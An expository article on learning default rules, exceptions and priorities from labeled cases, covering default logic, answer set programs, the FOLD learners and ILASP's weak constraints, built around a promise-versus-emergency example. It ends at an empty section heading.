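# Learning Default Rules, Exceptions and Priorities from Labeled Examples

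## Defaults, exceptions, priorities and the learning task

A default rule applies unless an exception holds. For example, "birds fly" has penguins among its exceptions, and a medical emergency can override "keep your promises". When two rules conflict, a priority determines which one prevails. Legislators, philosophers and programmers have long written such rules by hand. Researchers in artificial intelligence have also tried to learn them from labeled examples, which are descriptions of cases paired with the verdict a person or a court gave on each. The resulting set of rules, exceptions and priorities is called a learned theory. Such a theory is appealing because people might be able to read, check and correct it, which they can hardly do with the numerical weights of a neural network. Whether it can also fit the data is an open question.

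### Why promises need default rules

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and could prevent a serious accident by breaking the appointment. He thought breaking it would certainly be justified. Kant's view, as Ross describes it, conflicts with this judgment because the duty to keep promises has no exception for relieving distress. G. E. Moore's view, that the only duty is to produce good, gives the right answer about the accident. But Ross objected that if keeping the promise and helping someone else would do equal good, he would still think it his duty to keep the promise.

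Ross's own account rests on the idea of a prima facie duty. Keeping a promise is such a duty because it would be a duty proper if the act had no other morally significant character. Promise-keeping normally comes before benevolence, which prevails only when the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. Ross had no formula for this comparison. The agent studies the situation and forms a considered opinion about which duty is more pressing.

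A universal sentence of classical logic cannot express a rule of this sort, because a single exception makes the sentence false. Writing the exceptions into the condition does not solve the problem, as Antoniou (1998) shows in *A tutorial on default reasoning* with the example of a commuter who usually takes the bus. The commuter cannot list every possible obstacle in advance, such as a strike, icy streets or being late. Even with a complete list, the commuter would have to rule out every obstacle before applying the rule, which would take all morning. Replacing the list with one condition, "not abnormal", does not help much in classical logic either. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, use the example of the rule that university professors teach. Someone who knows only that Jones is a professor cannot prove that she is a normal one.

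People apply a default rule unless they have evidence against it, and they withdraw the conclusion when such evidence arrives. For example, if someone promised to keep an appointment, we conclude that she should keep it, but we no longer conclude this once we learn that there is an emergency. Reasoning with default rules is therefore nonmonotonic, unlike classical logic, which is monotonic because adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

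### Reiter's default logic

The best-known formal treatment comes from Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, who regarded default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn. A default in his logic has a prerequisite, a justification and a conclusion, in the form

    prerequisite : justification / conclusion

A reasoner who knows the prerequisite, and for whom the justification is consistent with everything else believed, may draw the conclusion. The promise rule becomes

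    promise : keep / keep

If the promise is the only known fact, nothing contradicts `keep`, so `keep` follows. If the reasoner also knows that there is an emergency and that an emergency rules out keeping the appointment, `keep` is inconsistent with the facts and the default does not apply. One can also write the exception into the justification, as `promise : keep and no emergency / keep`.

"Consistent with everything else believed" is difficult to define because what a reasoner believes depends on which other defaults it has already applied. Reiter's solution was the extension, a set of sentences that contains the known facts, is closed under logical deduction and under the defaults, and includes only what one can derive from the facts using defaults whose justifications are consistent with that same set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) points out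 that this definition is circular, so one has to guess a set and then verify that it qualifies.

Some default theories have no extension and some have several. Brewka and colleagues show how several can arise by making Professor Jones a department chair. If "chairs do not teach" is a strict rule, the only extension is one in which she does not teach. If it is a second default, there are two extensions, and she teaches in one but not the other. A skeptical reasoner accepts only what holds in both, so it reaches no verdict about her teaching. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever holds in at least one. Thomas and Vollmer (2010) report in *Complexity of Non-Monotonic Logics* that a theory with n defaults can have anywhere from zero to 2ⁿ extensions, and that deciding whether it has any is presumably harder than propositional satisfiability. A learning program that tries thousands of candidate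 theories would face this difficulty with each one, unless it restricts the form of the rules.

Reiter may not have captured everyday defaults at all. In *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning*, Denecker, Marek and Truszczyński (2011) argue that he formalized propositions about the reasoner's own knowledge, roughly "if I do not know otherwise, then...", and they attribute some of the logic's problems to the difference between these and everyday defaults. When learning from cases, this means that anything a case description leaves out is treated as absent. For example, if the person who wrote up a case left out the emergency, the promise rule still applies to that case.

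### The same rule as a logic program

Most of the learning methods do not work with Reiter's notation directly. They use logic programs, into which many defaults translate almost word for word. Wang, Shakerin and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-RM*, a paper on one such method, give the general scheme. Applied to the promise rule, with the exceptions gathered under one predicate `ab` for "abnormal", it yields

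    keep(X) :- promise(X), not ab(X).
    ab(X)   :- emergency(X).

The sign `:-` stands for "if", the comma for "and", and X for any case. `not` is negation as failure, so `not ab(X)` holds whenever the program cannot derive `ab(X)`. Antoniou compares this to concluding that a train does not exist because it is not in the timetable. Nobody has to prove that a case is normal, as they would in classical logic. New exceptions are easy to add as further rules for `ab`, without changing the promise rule. An exception can have its own exceptions, such as the emergency being a false alarm, and these go into the program in the same way.

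*The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (Gelfond and Lifschitz, 1988) introduced what are now called answer sets, which define what follows from a program with `not`. To test a guessed set of facts, one deletes every rule with a `not` condition that the guess contradicts, erases the `not` conditions from the other rules, and derives everything that follows from those rules. The guess is an answer set if the derived facts are exactly the guessed ones.

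A case with a promise, rain and an emergency has one answer set, which contains `ab` but not `keep`. If we guess that `ab` holds and `keep` does not, the promise rule is removed because it requires `not ab`. The exception rule derives `ab` from the emergency, so the result matches the guess. The opposite guess, with `keep` and without `ab`, fails because the exception rule still derives `ab`.

This program is stratified, which means that no predicate in it depends on its own negation. One can settle `ab` for every case first and `keep` afterwards, and a program that allows this always has exactly one answer set. Compare a version in which keeping and skipping the appointment are rivals:

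    keep(X) :- promise(X), not skip(X).
    skip(X) :- emergency(X), not keep(X).

Here `keep` depends on the absence of `skip`, and `skip` on the absence of `keep`. A case with both a promise and an emergency now has two answer sets, just as the professor who chairs her department had two extensions. Other programs, such as `p :- not p`, have none. Wang and colleagues restrict both the background knowledge and the learned rules to stratified programs to speed up training, because a simple interpreter can then replace a full answer set solver. As a result, their programs cannot leave a conflict open by returning two answer sets.

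### Priorities between defaults

An unresolved conflict between rules calls for a ranking. Antoniou lists several grounds for one: a more specific rule overrides a more general one, federal law overrides state law, a recent law overrides an older one, and a reliable source overrides an unreliable one. In his legal example, contracts with minors are usually unenforceable, but contracts with minors for the repayment of educational loans are enforceable. Both rules apply to a minor's educational loan contract, and the more specific one prevails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an ordered version of default logic in which the ranking discards extensions. A penguin is a bird, so the defaults "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" produce two extensions, and ranking the penguin default higher leaves only the one in which the penguin does not fly.

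For the promise the two defaults are

    d1:  promise : keep / keep
    d2:  emergency : not keep / not keep      (d2 has priority over d1)

When there is both a promise and an emergency, d2 prevails and the appointment is skipped, as it was with the explicit exception. In the logic program, deleting `not keep(X)` from the rule for `skip` gives the emergency rule priority. The remaining rule, `skip(X) :- emergency(X)`, has the same form as the exception rule, with `skip` in place of `ab`. Here, the exception and the priority give the same verdict on keeping the appointment.

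They still record different things. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, distinguish two ways in which one consideration can defeat another. Suppose you have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. Your reason to rescue Max rebuts your reason to meet Emma because it is stronger and supports an incompatible action. Now suppose Eric tells you that Tweety is a bird, and you then learn that Eric is unreliable about birds. This undercuts your reason to think that Tweety is a bird without giving you a reason to think the opposite. A promise can be defeated in both ways. An emergency rebuts it, while being released from it undercuts it and leaves you free to go or stay home. A priority between conflicting conclusions can represent the emergency. The predicate `ab` can represent both the emergency and the release, but someone reading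 the rules could not tell which kind of defeat was meant. Nair and Horty also describe considerations that only weaken a reason, such as learning that a witness has poor eyesight. Neither a plain exception nor a fixed ranking captures these well.

According to Antoniou, the main drawback of fixed priorities is that the user has to supply all of them and they are not supposed to change. Learning priorities from cases is one way to address the first problem.

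### The learning task and four cases

Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning that searches for logical rules which, together with background knowledge, fit labeled examples. In Wang and colleagues' definition, the learner receives background knowledge B, a set of positive examples, a set of negative examples, and a language bias, which restricts the predicates and rule forms it may use. It must find a set of rules H such that B and H together are consistent, entail every positive example, and entail no negative example.

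Four cases about a promised appointment are enough to see what this involves.

| Case | Facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | promise | keep |
| c2 | promise, rain | keep |
| c3 | promise, rain, emergency | do not keep |
| c4 | none of these | do not keep |

The background knowledge consists of the facts in the middle column. The positive examples are `keep(c1)` and `keep(c2)`, and the negative examples are `keep(c3)` and `keep(c4)`. The language bias allows the predicates `promise`, `rain` and `emergency`, an auxiliary predicate `ab`, and the word `not`.

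A theory is easy to find by hand. The rule "keep in every case" is wrong about c3 and c4. Adding the condition `promise(X)` takes care of c4 and leaves c3 as the only mistake. Rain cannot be the exception, because it also rained in c2, where the verdict was to keep the appointment. The emergency occurs only in c3. This leads back to the program above:

    keep(X) :- promise(X), not ab(X).
    ab(X)   :- emergency(X).

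In c1 and c2, `ab` is not derivable, so `keep` follows. In c3, the emergency makes `ab` derivable, so the promise rule does not apply. It does not apply in c4 either, because there is no promise.

No theory built from general rules over these three facts can fit the cases without `not`. Case c3 has every fact of c2 and more, so any rule that derives `keep` in c2 from facts that are present also derives it in c3, but the two cases have opposite verdicts. The data therefore show that the theory needs exceptions.

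The language bias also matters. If the learner could name individual cases, `keep(c1)` and `keep(c2)` would satisfy the definition but decide nothing about new cases. Even if it can't, the exception `ab(X) :- rain(X), emergency(X)` fits the four verdicts as well as an exception for emergencies alone. The two theories disagree about a promise and an emergency on a dry day, when the narrower exception would have people keep the appointment. Common sense and a preference for shorter rules both favor the exception for emergencies alone, but the table doesn't favor either one.

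The negative label on c3 can be read in two ways. The definition requires only that `keep(c3)` not follow from the theory. Without any ranking, the defaults d1 and d2 already satisfy this for a skeptical reasoner, who would conclude neither `keep` nor its opposite. But if the people who judged c3 meant that one ought to stay and help, then "not keep" has to follow from the theory, and the learner must find the priority of d2 over d1.

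### What to learn and what to fix in advance

Researchers disagree about how much of such a theory a program should find for itself. Some want it to learn whole rules. FOLD, from which the method of Wang and colleagues descends, learns a default rule and then its exceptions, while learners based on assumption-based argumentation treat an exception as an attack on an assumption. Others want people to name the relevant reasons, here the promise and the emergency, and use the cases only to rank them. This is the approach of programs that learn weak constraints, which rank possible outcomes by penalty, and of the reason model of legal precedent, which derives priorities from decided cases. Another approach is to train a neural network on the verdicts and then extract rules from it, on the grounds that networks cope better with large and messy data. More recently, researchers have asked language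 models to write the rules and exceptions, using what the models have learned from text about promises and emergencies.

Some philosophers doubt that any finite set of rules and priorities would be enough. Jonathan Dancy argues that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason for the opposite, and concludes that moral judgment does not rest on general principles. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) uses default logic to examine that argument. In this logic, one default can remove another from consideration, and the priorities among defaults can depend on further defaults.

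## Learning rules and nested exceptions by greedy search

A learner that takes both rules and exceptions from data must choose among an enormous number of theories. Greedy search makes this manageable by building a theory one condition at a time, adding whichever condition scores best on the cases at hand and never revising earlier choices. The best-known greedy methods for default rules are the FOLD family, which Gopal Gupta's group at the University of Texas at Dallas has developed since 2017. Gupta, Wang and colleagues argue in *Logic-based Explainable and Incremental Machine Learning* that most datasets record human activity, such as bank officials approving loans, and that default rules describe such decisions faithfully and briefly. If they are right, people don't have to specify the exceptions in advance.

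### Two methods from the 1990s

In the early 1990s, Michael Bain and Stephen Muggleton devised closed-world specialization, a way to repair a rule that is too general. Suppose a learner has learned the rule "keep every promise", which is wrong about case c3, the promise with rain and an emergency. The repair adds the condition `not ab(X)` to the rule, where `ab` is a new predicate, and records `ab(c3)` as a fact. The learner can then look for a rule, such as `ab(X) :- emergency(X)`, that covers the recorded exceptions.

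Yannis Dimopoulos and Antonis Kakas proposed a different representation in 1995. Their learner also looks for patterns among the cases that a rule gets wrong, but it turns each pattern into a rule with the opposite conclusion and gives that rule priority:

    r1:  keep(X)      if  promise(X)
    r2:  not keep(X)  if  promise(X), emergency(X)      (r2 has priority over r1)

Here "not" is classical negation, so r2 concludes that one should not keep the appointment in c3, whereas a rule for `ab` would only stop the promise rule from applying. But ordinary Prolog, the standard logic programming language, cannot directly run a program that uses classical negation, according to Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017) in *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*. Their algorithm, FOLD, therefore follows Bain and Muggleton in using `ab` with negation as failure.

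### FOLD on the promise cases

FOLD extends FOIL, a rule learner that Ross Quinlan published in 1990. It works as follows.

1. Start with a rule that has no conditions, such as "keep in every case".
2. Score every positive condition and add the best one, as long as its score is above zero. Repeat while the rule still covers negative examples.
3. If no condition scores above zero and some negative examples remain, swap the positive and negative examples and call the whole procedure again. The rules that come back define a new predicate `ab0`, and `not ab0(X)` joins the original rule.
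4. If this finds no pattern either, list the remaining positive examples by name.
5. Remove the positive examples that the finished rule covers, and start a new rule for the rest.

The score is FOIL's information gain. If a rule covers p0 positive and n0 negative examples before a condition is added, and p1 and n1 afterwards, then

    gain = t × [ log2( p1 / (p1 + n1) ) − log2( p0 / (p0 + n0) ) ]

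where t is the number of positive examples that the rule still covers. The bracket measures how much purer the covered set has become, and multiplying by t favors conditions that keep many positive examples.

Of the four promise cases from the previous section, two are positive examples and two are negative. Adding `promise` keeps both positive examples and one negative example, c3, so its gain is 2 × (log2(2/3) − log2(1/2)), or about 0.83. Rain occurs in one positive and one negative example, the same proportion as before, so its gain is 0. `emergency` covers no positive examples, so its gain is also 0. FOLD therefore begins with `keep(X) :- promise(X)`.

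This rule still covers c3. At the second step, `rain` scores −0.42 and `emergency` scores 0, so FOLD stops adding conditions, swaps the examples, and looks for a rule that covers c3 but not c1 or c2. `emergency` now scores 1.58 and `rain` scores 0.58, so `emergency` becomes the exception. The result is the theory derived by hand in the previous section, with `ab0` in place of `ab`.

Because step 2 considers only positive conditions, it can't choose `not emergency`, which would also have scored 0.83 at the first step. FOIL allows negated conditions from the start and could have chosen it. Shakerin and colleagues show the same problem with a table containing a penguin, a cat and two birds that fly. FOIL learns from it that anything that is neither a cat nor a penguin flies, while FOLD learns that birds fly unless they are penguins.

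Shakerin and colleagues prove that FOLD always terminates with a theory that covers every positive training example and no negative one. Step 4 makes this guarantee weaker than it sounds. When they added a flying jet with no recorded properties to the bird table, FOLD returned an extra rule saying that anything on the list [jet] flies. Such a list fits the training data but doesn't help classify new cases. They treat examples that have to be listed this way as noise.

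### A promise, an emergency and help at hand

We now add a fifth case, c5, in which there is a promise and an emergency but other people are already helping, and the verdict is to keep the appointment. FOLD does not represent this as an exception to an exception, though a person would probably describe it that way. The table shows the gains at the first two steps.

| Condition | Four cases, step 1 | Four cases, step 2 | Five cases, step 1 | Five cases, step 2 |
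|---|---|---|---|---|
| promise | 0.83 | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |
| rain | 0 | −0.42 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| emergency | 0 | 0 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
| help | – | – | 0.74 | 0.42 |

`promise` wins the first step again. At the second step, however, `help` has a positive gain, because the only case with help at hand is a positive one. FOLD accepts any gain above zero, so it adds `help` before it ever considers an exception. The finished rule covers only c5. FOLD then starts again with c1 and c2 and goes through the same steps as before, which gives

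    keep(X) :- promise(X), help(X).
    keep(X) :- promise(X), not ab0(X).
    ab0(X)  :- emergency(X).

(This run follows the later, corrected pseudocode. Two lines of the 2017 version, taken literally, discard cases that the next step needs.) The same thing happens in Shakerin and colleagues' example of nested exceptions, where penguins don't fly but "superpenguins" do. FOLD returns one rule that birds fly unless they are penguins, and a separate rule that superpenguins fly.

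The two flat rules give the same verdicts as a nested exception for every combination of these four facts, but editing them can have different effects. In a nested theory, adding `ab0(X) :- released(X)` is enough to make being released from a promise an exception too. In the flat theory, the first rule has no `ab0` condition, so it still requires someone who has been released to keep the appointment whenever help is at hand. The editor would have to notice this and correct both rules.

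FOLD does nest exceptions when it finds no useful positive condition first. On a dataset of about 8,000 mushrooms, it learned that a mushroom with a narrow gill is poisonous unless it has no odor, and that this exception does not apply if the mushrooms grow in clusters or the stalk is scaly below the ring. The full theory also has three simpler rules for poisonous mushrooms and another nested exception, and was 100 percent accurate.

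### From FOLD-R to FOLD-SE

FOLD handles only categorical features. FOLD-R, from the same 2017 paper, adds numeric ones. It sorts a feature's values, tries a threshold between each pair of neighbors and keeps the one with the highest gain. From a small table recording the weather and whether people played tennis, it learned that they play at temperatures up to 75 degrees, except on rainy, windy days and on sunny days with humidity of 95 or more. Shakerin and colleagues compared FOLD-R with ALEPH, a widely used inductive logic programming system that does not learn exceptions automatically. On 125 Japanese credit applications, FOLD-R learned four rules with exceptions and was 81 percent accurate, against 53 percent for ALEPH. On two datasets where FOLD-R found no exceptions, the two systems' accuracies were within a percentage point of each other, which suggests that the exceptions account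 for much of the improvement.

FOLD-R was too slow for large tables because it reclassified all the examples for every threshold. *FOLD-R++* (Wang and Gupta, 2021) counts the positive and negative examples at each value once, then keeps running totals (prefix sums) that give the counts for every threshold. For M examples and N distinct values, this reduces the work per feature from the order of M × N to the order of M. FOLD-R++ also allows negated conditions in the main rule. A setting called the exception ratio determines when it stops adding conditions and starts looking for exceptions. At the usual value of 0.5, this happens once the rule covers at most half as many negative examples as positive ones.

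On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether each of 32,561 Americans earns more than $50,000 a year, FOLD-R took over four days and produced about 600 rules, while FOLD-R++ took ten seconds and produced 17. Accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.84. Much of the improvement came from the exception ratio. With the ratio set to zero, FOLD-R++ took around ten minutes and produced hundreds of rules.

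The ratio also changes what happens to the fifth promise case. After choosing `promise`, the rule covers three positive examples and one negative, so FOLD-R++ starts learning exceptions immediately and never learns a separate rule for `help`. But `emergency` and `rain` tie as explanations of c3, since each is also present in one case with the verdict "keep". The published pseudocode breaks the tie by taking the column that comes first. With the columns in the order promise, rain, emergency and help, the exception becomes "rain and emergency", so the verdict for an emergency on a dry day would be to keep the appointment. If the rain column comes last, the exception becomes "emergency and no help".

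Three more cases settle the matter. Add two plain promises with the verdict "keep", and a promise with an emergency, no rain and no help with the verdict "do not keep". FOLD-R++ then returns the nested theory whatever the order of the columns:

    keep(X) :- promise(X), not ab0(X).
    ab0(X)  :- emergency(X), not ab1(X).
    ab1(X)  :- help(X).

So whether the learner finds the structure a person has in mind depends on both the verdicts and how often each kind of case appears in the data.

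FOLD-RM, by Wang and colleagues, is one of two further versions that extend the method to other tasks. It handles more than two possible verdicts. It finds the most common verdict among the remaining cases, learns one rule for it, removes the cases that the rule covers, and repeats. A rule applies only if all earlier rules have failed, so rules learned earlier take priority. Their order depends largely on how common each verdict is, and the learner does not infer it from conflicts between reasons.

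*FOLD-TR* (Wang and Gupta, 2022) learns to rank items. It turns a ranked list into pairs and uses the differences between the two items in each pair to learn rules for when the first is better. For Boston house prices, it learned seven rules with exceptions nested four deep, starting from the default that the house with more rooms is more expensive. Its accuracy on pairs was 0.82. On wine quality and student performance, it found only 17 and 23 percent, respectively, of the pairs in which the first item was better.

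The most recent of these versions, FOLD-SE, aims at short theories. Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, replace information gain with a score they call Magic Gini Impurity. They print the ordinary formula for Gini impurity, a standard measure of how mixed a group is, but the scores in their worked examples fit a different one:

    score = − [ √(tp × fp) + √(tn × fn) ] / (number of cases)

Here tp and fp are the numbers of positive and negative examples that a condition covers, and fn and tn are the numbers it leaves out. A condition that perfectly separates positive from negative examples scores 0, the maximum. Using this score in FOLD-R++ cut the average number of rules on 18 datasets from 17.5 to 8.3, with average accuracy unchanged at 0.88. It made no such difference to decision trees, and Wang and Gupta do not know why.

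Their other change removes the "long tail" of rules that each cover very few examples. In one run on Adult, FOLD-R++ learned nine rules. The first two covered 3,428 and 1,999 test cases, and none of the other seven covered more than two. FOLD-SE discards any rule that covers less than a set share of the training examples, 0.5 percent by default. On Adult, this leaves two rules. The first predicts that an unmarried person earns at most $50,000 if their capital gains are at most $6,849. The second predicts the same for a married person if their capital gains are at most $5,013 and their education level is at most 12.

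Neither rule has an exception, nor do the two rules that FOLD-SE learned for predicting rain in Australia. The threshold applies to exception rules too, and on the rain data it removes any that cover fewer than about 650 days. This does little harm when the goal is average accuracy. But if an emergency justified breaking one promise in a thousand, FOLD-SE would drop that exception at its default setting. Users can lower the threshold, but this makes the theory longer.

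### Accuracy, size and speed

Wang and Gupta compared FOLD-SE with RIPPER, a rule learner from 1995, and with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and is usually accurate but hard to read. They trained on nine tenths of each dataset, tested on the remaining tenth and averaged the results over ten such splits. Each cell below gives accuracy, the average number of rules and the training time.

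| Dataset (cases) | RIPPER | FOLD-R++ | FOLD-SE | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (270) | 0.76, 5.4 rules, 0.3 s | 0.77, 15.9 rules, 0.04 s | 0.74, 4.0 rules, 0.01 s | 0.82, 0.2 s |
| Mushroom (8,124) | 1.00, 8.3 rules, 0.9 s | 1.00, 7.9 rules, 0.3 s | 1.00, 5.7 rules, 0.3 s | 1.00, 0.7 s |
| EEG (14,980) | 0.55, 43.4 rules, 13 s | 0.72, 69.1 rules, 2.7 s | 0.67, 5.1 rules, 1.2 s | 0.64, 46 s |
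| Adult (32,561) | 0.71, 41.4 rules, 63 s | 0.84, 16.8 rules, 2.5 s | 0.84, 2.0 rules, 1.7 s | 0.87, 425 s |
| Rain in Australia (145,460) | 0.63, 180.1 rules, 52 min | 0.79, 48.2 rules, 26 s | 0.82, 2.5 rules, 10 s | 0.84, 385 s |

XGBoost and FOLD-SE both averaged 0.88 across the 17 datasets that XGBoost could process. XGBoost ran out of memory on a table of 30,000 credit card customers because it needed a separate column for every category. This would have taken about 39 gigabytes, while FOLD-SE needed 53 megabytes.

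The speed and small number of rules are impressive, but the accuracy figures need careful interpretation. About three quarters of the people in Adult earn at most $50,000, and more than three quarters of the days in the Australian dataset are followed by a dry day. Always predicting the more common class would therefore be more accurate than RIPPER on both datasets and nearly as accurate as FOLD-R++ on the Australian one. RIPPER seems to have been poorly tuned, so its results are probably not a fair measure of rule learning without exceptions.

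The XGBoost baselines also vary between papers. The FOLD-RM paper reports XGBoost accuracies of 0.29 on a dataset of dry beans and 0.51 on one of weightlifting exercises, which make FOLD-RM appear far superior. The FOLD-SE paper reports 0.93 and 1.00 for XGBoost on the same datasets, slightly above FOLD-RM on the beans and level with it on the exercises. FOLD-RM also did badly on some tasks with many verdicts. On the Avila dataset, which has twelve, its accuracy was 0.33, compared with 1.00 for XGBoost.

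A reported accuracy of 0.99 in predicting who survived the Titanic is probably a mistake. The theory behind it predicts that every man died, but about one man in five survived, so it cannot be 99 percent accurate. The figure would make sense if the researchers had used the sample answers from the competition site Kaggle, in which every woman survives and every man dies.

Short theories can also miss real structure. On the EEG data, where the task is to predict from brain activity whether a person's eyes are open, an ordinary decision tree with over 1,100 nodes scored 0.85, while FOLD-SE scored 0.67 with about twelve conditions. The tree is too large to read in full, but the pattern it found was evidently real.

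### Adding the abnormality predicate afterwards

FOLD learns exceptions as part of its search. Khan and Belle's *Abnormal Predicates* (2025) instead uses an existing rule learner, ProbFOIL, and invents a predicate for the exceptions afterwards. The method switches off ProbFOIL's penalty for long rules so that it returns a rule that lists every exception, such as "birds fly if they are not penguins, ostriches or dodos". It then collects the negated categories, labels all their members `ab_bird` in the data, and runs ProbFOIL again. The second run returns the rule that birds fly unless they are abnormal.

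The new predicate, `ab_bird`, can help with later tasks. In one made-up dataset, the flightless birds other than penguins came from Australia. On its own, ProbFOIL described the Australian birds by excluding five other species. With `ab_bird`, it learned that they are the abnormal birds that are not penguins. Learning took longer overall, about 20 seconds instead of 9, although in a similar test with English birds the time fell from 6 seconds to under 4.

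Khan and Belle tested their method only on small datasets they made themselves, with at most 1,000 entries, and they assume that the data are complete and correct. They also describe a problem that more computing power would not solve. If every bird in the data is alive, the program cannot determine whether penguins are abnormal birds or abnormal living things. The data fit both descriptions, although a person knows which one makes sense.

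### What greedy search can miss

The main objection to all these methods is that choosing the best condition at each step may not produce the best theory. Shakerin and colleagues, and later Wang and Gupta, acknowledge this. FOLD fails on a simple example in which driving is lawful only on the left in Britain and on the right in France. Given one example of each of the four combinations, neither the country nor the side of the road has any gain on its own, because each value occurs once in a lawful case and once in an unlawful one. FOLD therefore finds no condition to add at the first step and lists the two lawful cases by name, even though two short rules would cover them. FOLD-R++ finds those rules because it accepts the best available condition even if that condition is uninformative by itself. But it still considers one condition at a time, so in the fifth promise case its choice depended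 on the order of the columns.

The later versions are also limited to stratified programs, but greedy search is not inherently limited to them. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) extended FOLD to XFOLD, which learns programs with several answer sets. XFOLD can learn rules for coloring a map so that no neighbors share a color, a problem with many correct solutions. The group returned to stratified programs for speed.

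The group answers both objections by arguing that greedy search scales better. According to Shakerin and Gupta, systems that search through all possible rules become unusable as the number of available predicates grows, and ILASP, the leading system of this kind, keeps its search feasible by ruling out invented predicates such as `ab`. Greedy search also has a poor worst case, since its running time would grow with the cube of the number of cases if every rule covered one example and every condition excluded one. In practice, FOLD-SE processed over 130,000 training cases in ten seconds.

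This argument is strong for large tables of loans or weather records. It is weaker for judgments about promises, or for court decisions in a narrow area of law, where there may be only a few dozen or a few hundred cases. Waiting an hour for a better theory would be acceptable there, and a rare exception may be exactly what people want the theory to contain.

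## Learning preference orderings by exact search

Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda of Imperial College London developed ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs) as an alternative to greedy search. A person declares which rules a theory may contain, and ILASP returns an optimal theory whenever those rules can explain the examples. It can also learn which outcomes people prefer, and it expresses these preferences in the same language as its rules.

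### Examples that describe answer sets

Each FOLD program has one answer set, so a single fact such as `keep(c1)` is enough for an example. An ILASP program may have several answer sets, and ILASP's examples describe what those sets contain. *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2015) uses partial interpretations for this purpose. A partial interpretation lists the facts that must be present (inclusions) and the facts that must be absent (exclusions). An answer set extends a partial interpretation if it contains every inclusion and no exclusion.

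The task, which they call learning from answer sets, is to find a set H of permitted rules that meets two conditions, given background knowledge B:

- For every positive example, at least one answer set of B and H together extends it.
- For every negative example, no answer set of B and H together extends it.

Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, illustrate this with three coins. One round of tosses gives heads, tails, heads, and the next gives heads, heads, tails. A program with only one answer set could not represent both rounds. From these two positive examples, ILASP learns that every coin lands on heads or tails but not both. Given a negative example with the inclusion "coin 1 shows tails", ILASP adds the fact that coin 1 always shows heads.

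Many examples also come with their own circumstances. *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2016) lets each example have a context, a small program that applies only to that example. In the promise cases, c3 has the promise, the rain and the emergency in its context and `keep` as its exclusion. c1 has only the promise in its context and `keep` as its inclusion.

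Among the theories that cover all examples, ILASP looks for one with the fewest literals, counting both conclusions and conditions. Suppose the language bias permits ordinary rules for `keep` whose conditions are the three facts or their negations. The optimal theory for the four cases is then

    keep :- promise, not emergency.

It has three literals, whereas the version with `ab` has five.

The shortest theory is not always the sensible one. If we add the fifth case, in which other people are already helping, the optimum has five literals:

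    keep :- promise, not emergency.
    keep :- help.

The second rule requires people to keep appointments they never promised to keep when help is available. The nested exception has six literals, so ILASP chooses the shorter theory instead. A sixth case with help, no promise and the verdict "do not keep" would rule out that bad theory, but several six-literal theories would then tie, and ILASP would return one of them arbitrarily.

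### Weights and levels

A weak constraint attaches a cost to a condition. It has the form

    :~ conditions. [weight@level, terms]

An answer set that meets the conditions pays the weight at the given level. To compare two answer sets, one adds up their costs at the highest level, and the one with the lower sum wins. Lower levels matter only if the higher ones tie. Suppose someone on the way to lunch passes an accident and has these preferences:

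    :~ leave_victim.   [1@2]
    :~ break_promise.  [5@1]

| Option | Cost at level 2 | Cost at level 1 | Cost if both are on one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: help and break the promise | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B: keep the promise and leave the victim | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Option A is preferred because it has the lower penalty at level 2, and it would still be preferred if the penalty for breaking the promise were 5,000. If both constraints are on the same level, B is preferred because its total penalty is 1 and A's is 5. The language can therefore express both a strict priority, which no amount of a lesser consideration can outweigh, and a sum in which considerations trade off. Ross's view of promises and benevolence is closer to the sum.

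The terms after the level determine which violations of a weak constraint are counted separately. In the 2015 paper's example, a university assigns interviews to slots on different days. With no terms, a weak constraint on assigned slots adds a penalty of 1 however many slots the schedule uses. With the day as a term, the penalty is 1 per day used, and with both the day and the slot, it is 1 per interview.

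### Why preferences need ordering examples

A system cannot learn weak constraints from positive and negative examples alone. These examples only specify what should or should not be an answer set, and weak constraints never add or remove answer sets. If a theory with a weak constraint covers all the examples, the same theory without it also covers them and is shorter, so an optimal theory would never contain a weak constraint.

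Law and colleagues solve this with ordering examples, which are pairs of partial interpretations in which the first should be preferred to the second. The rival rules for `keep` and `skip` from the first section gave two answer sets for a case with both a promise and an emergency. If the judges of c3 thought that skipping the appointment was better, an ordering example can rank the `skip` answer set above the `keep` one. A single weak constraint, `:~ keep. [1@1]`, would explain this ordering. It doesn't change the result for a promise alone, where the only answer set is to keep the appointment, so it has the same effect as giving the emergency default priority over the promise default.

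A partial interpretation can match several answer sets, so there are two kinds of ordering example. A brave ordering requires at least one matching pair of answer sets to be in the right order, while a cautious ordering requires every matching pair to be.

For example, suppose a schedule has two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday. In the preferred description, both Monday slots are in use and Tuesday is free, so only one schedule matches. In the other description, the first slot on each day is in use and the remaining slots are unspecified, so four schedules match. A penalty per day satisfies the cautious ordering, since the first schedule uses one day and the other four use two. A penalty per interview satisfies only the brave ordering, because one of the four schedules also has two interviews and ties with the first. A single fixed penalty satisfies neither ordering.

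Law and colleagues tested whether ILASP could recover such preferences by drawing 100 random sets of one to three weak constraints about interviews over three days. The language bias permitted 184 weak constraints, which can form over a million theories of at most three constraints each. With about ten ordering examples, ILASP correctly predicted 90 percent of comparisons between schedules. Examples that specified less than half of a schedule helped little.

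### From ILASP1 to FastLAS

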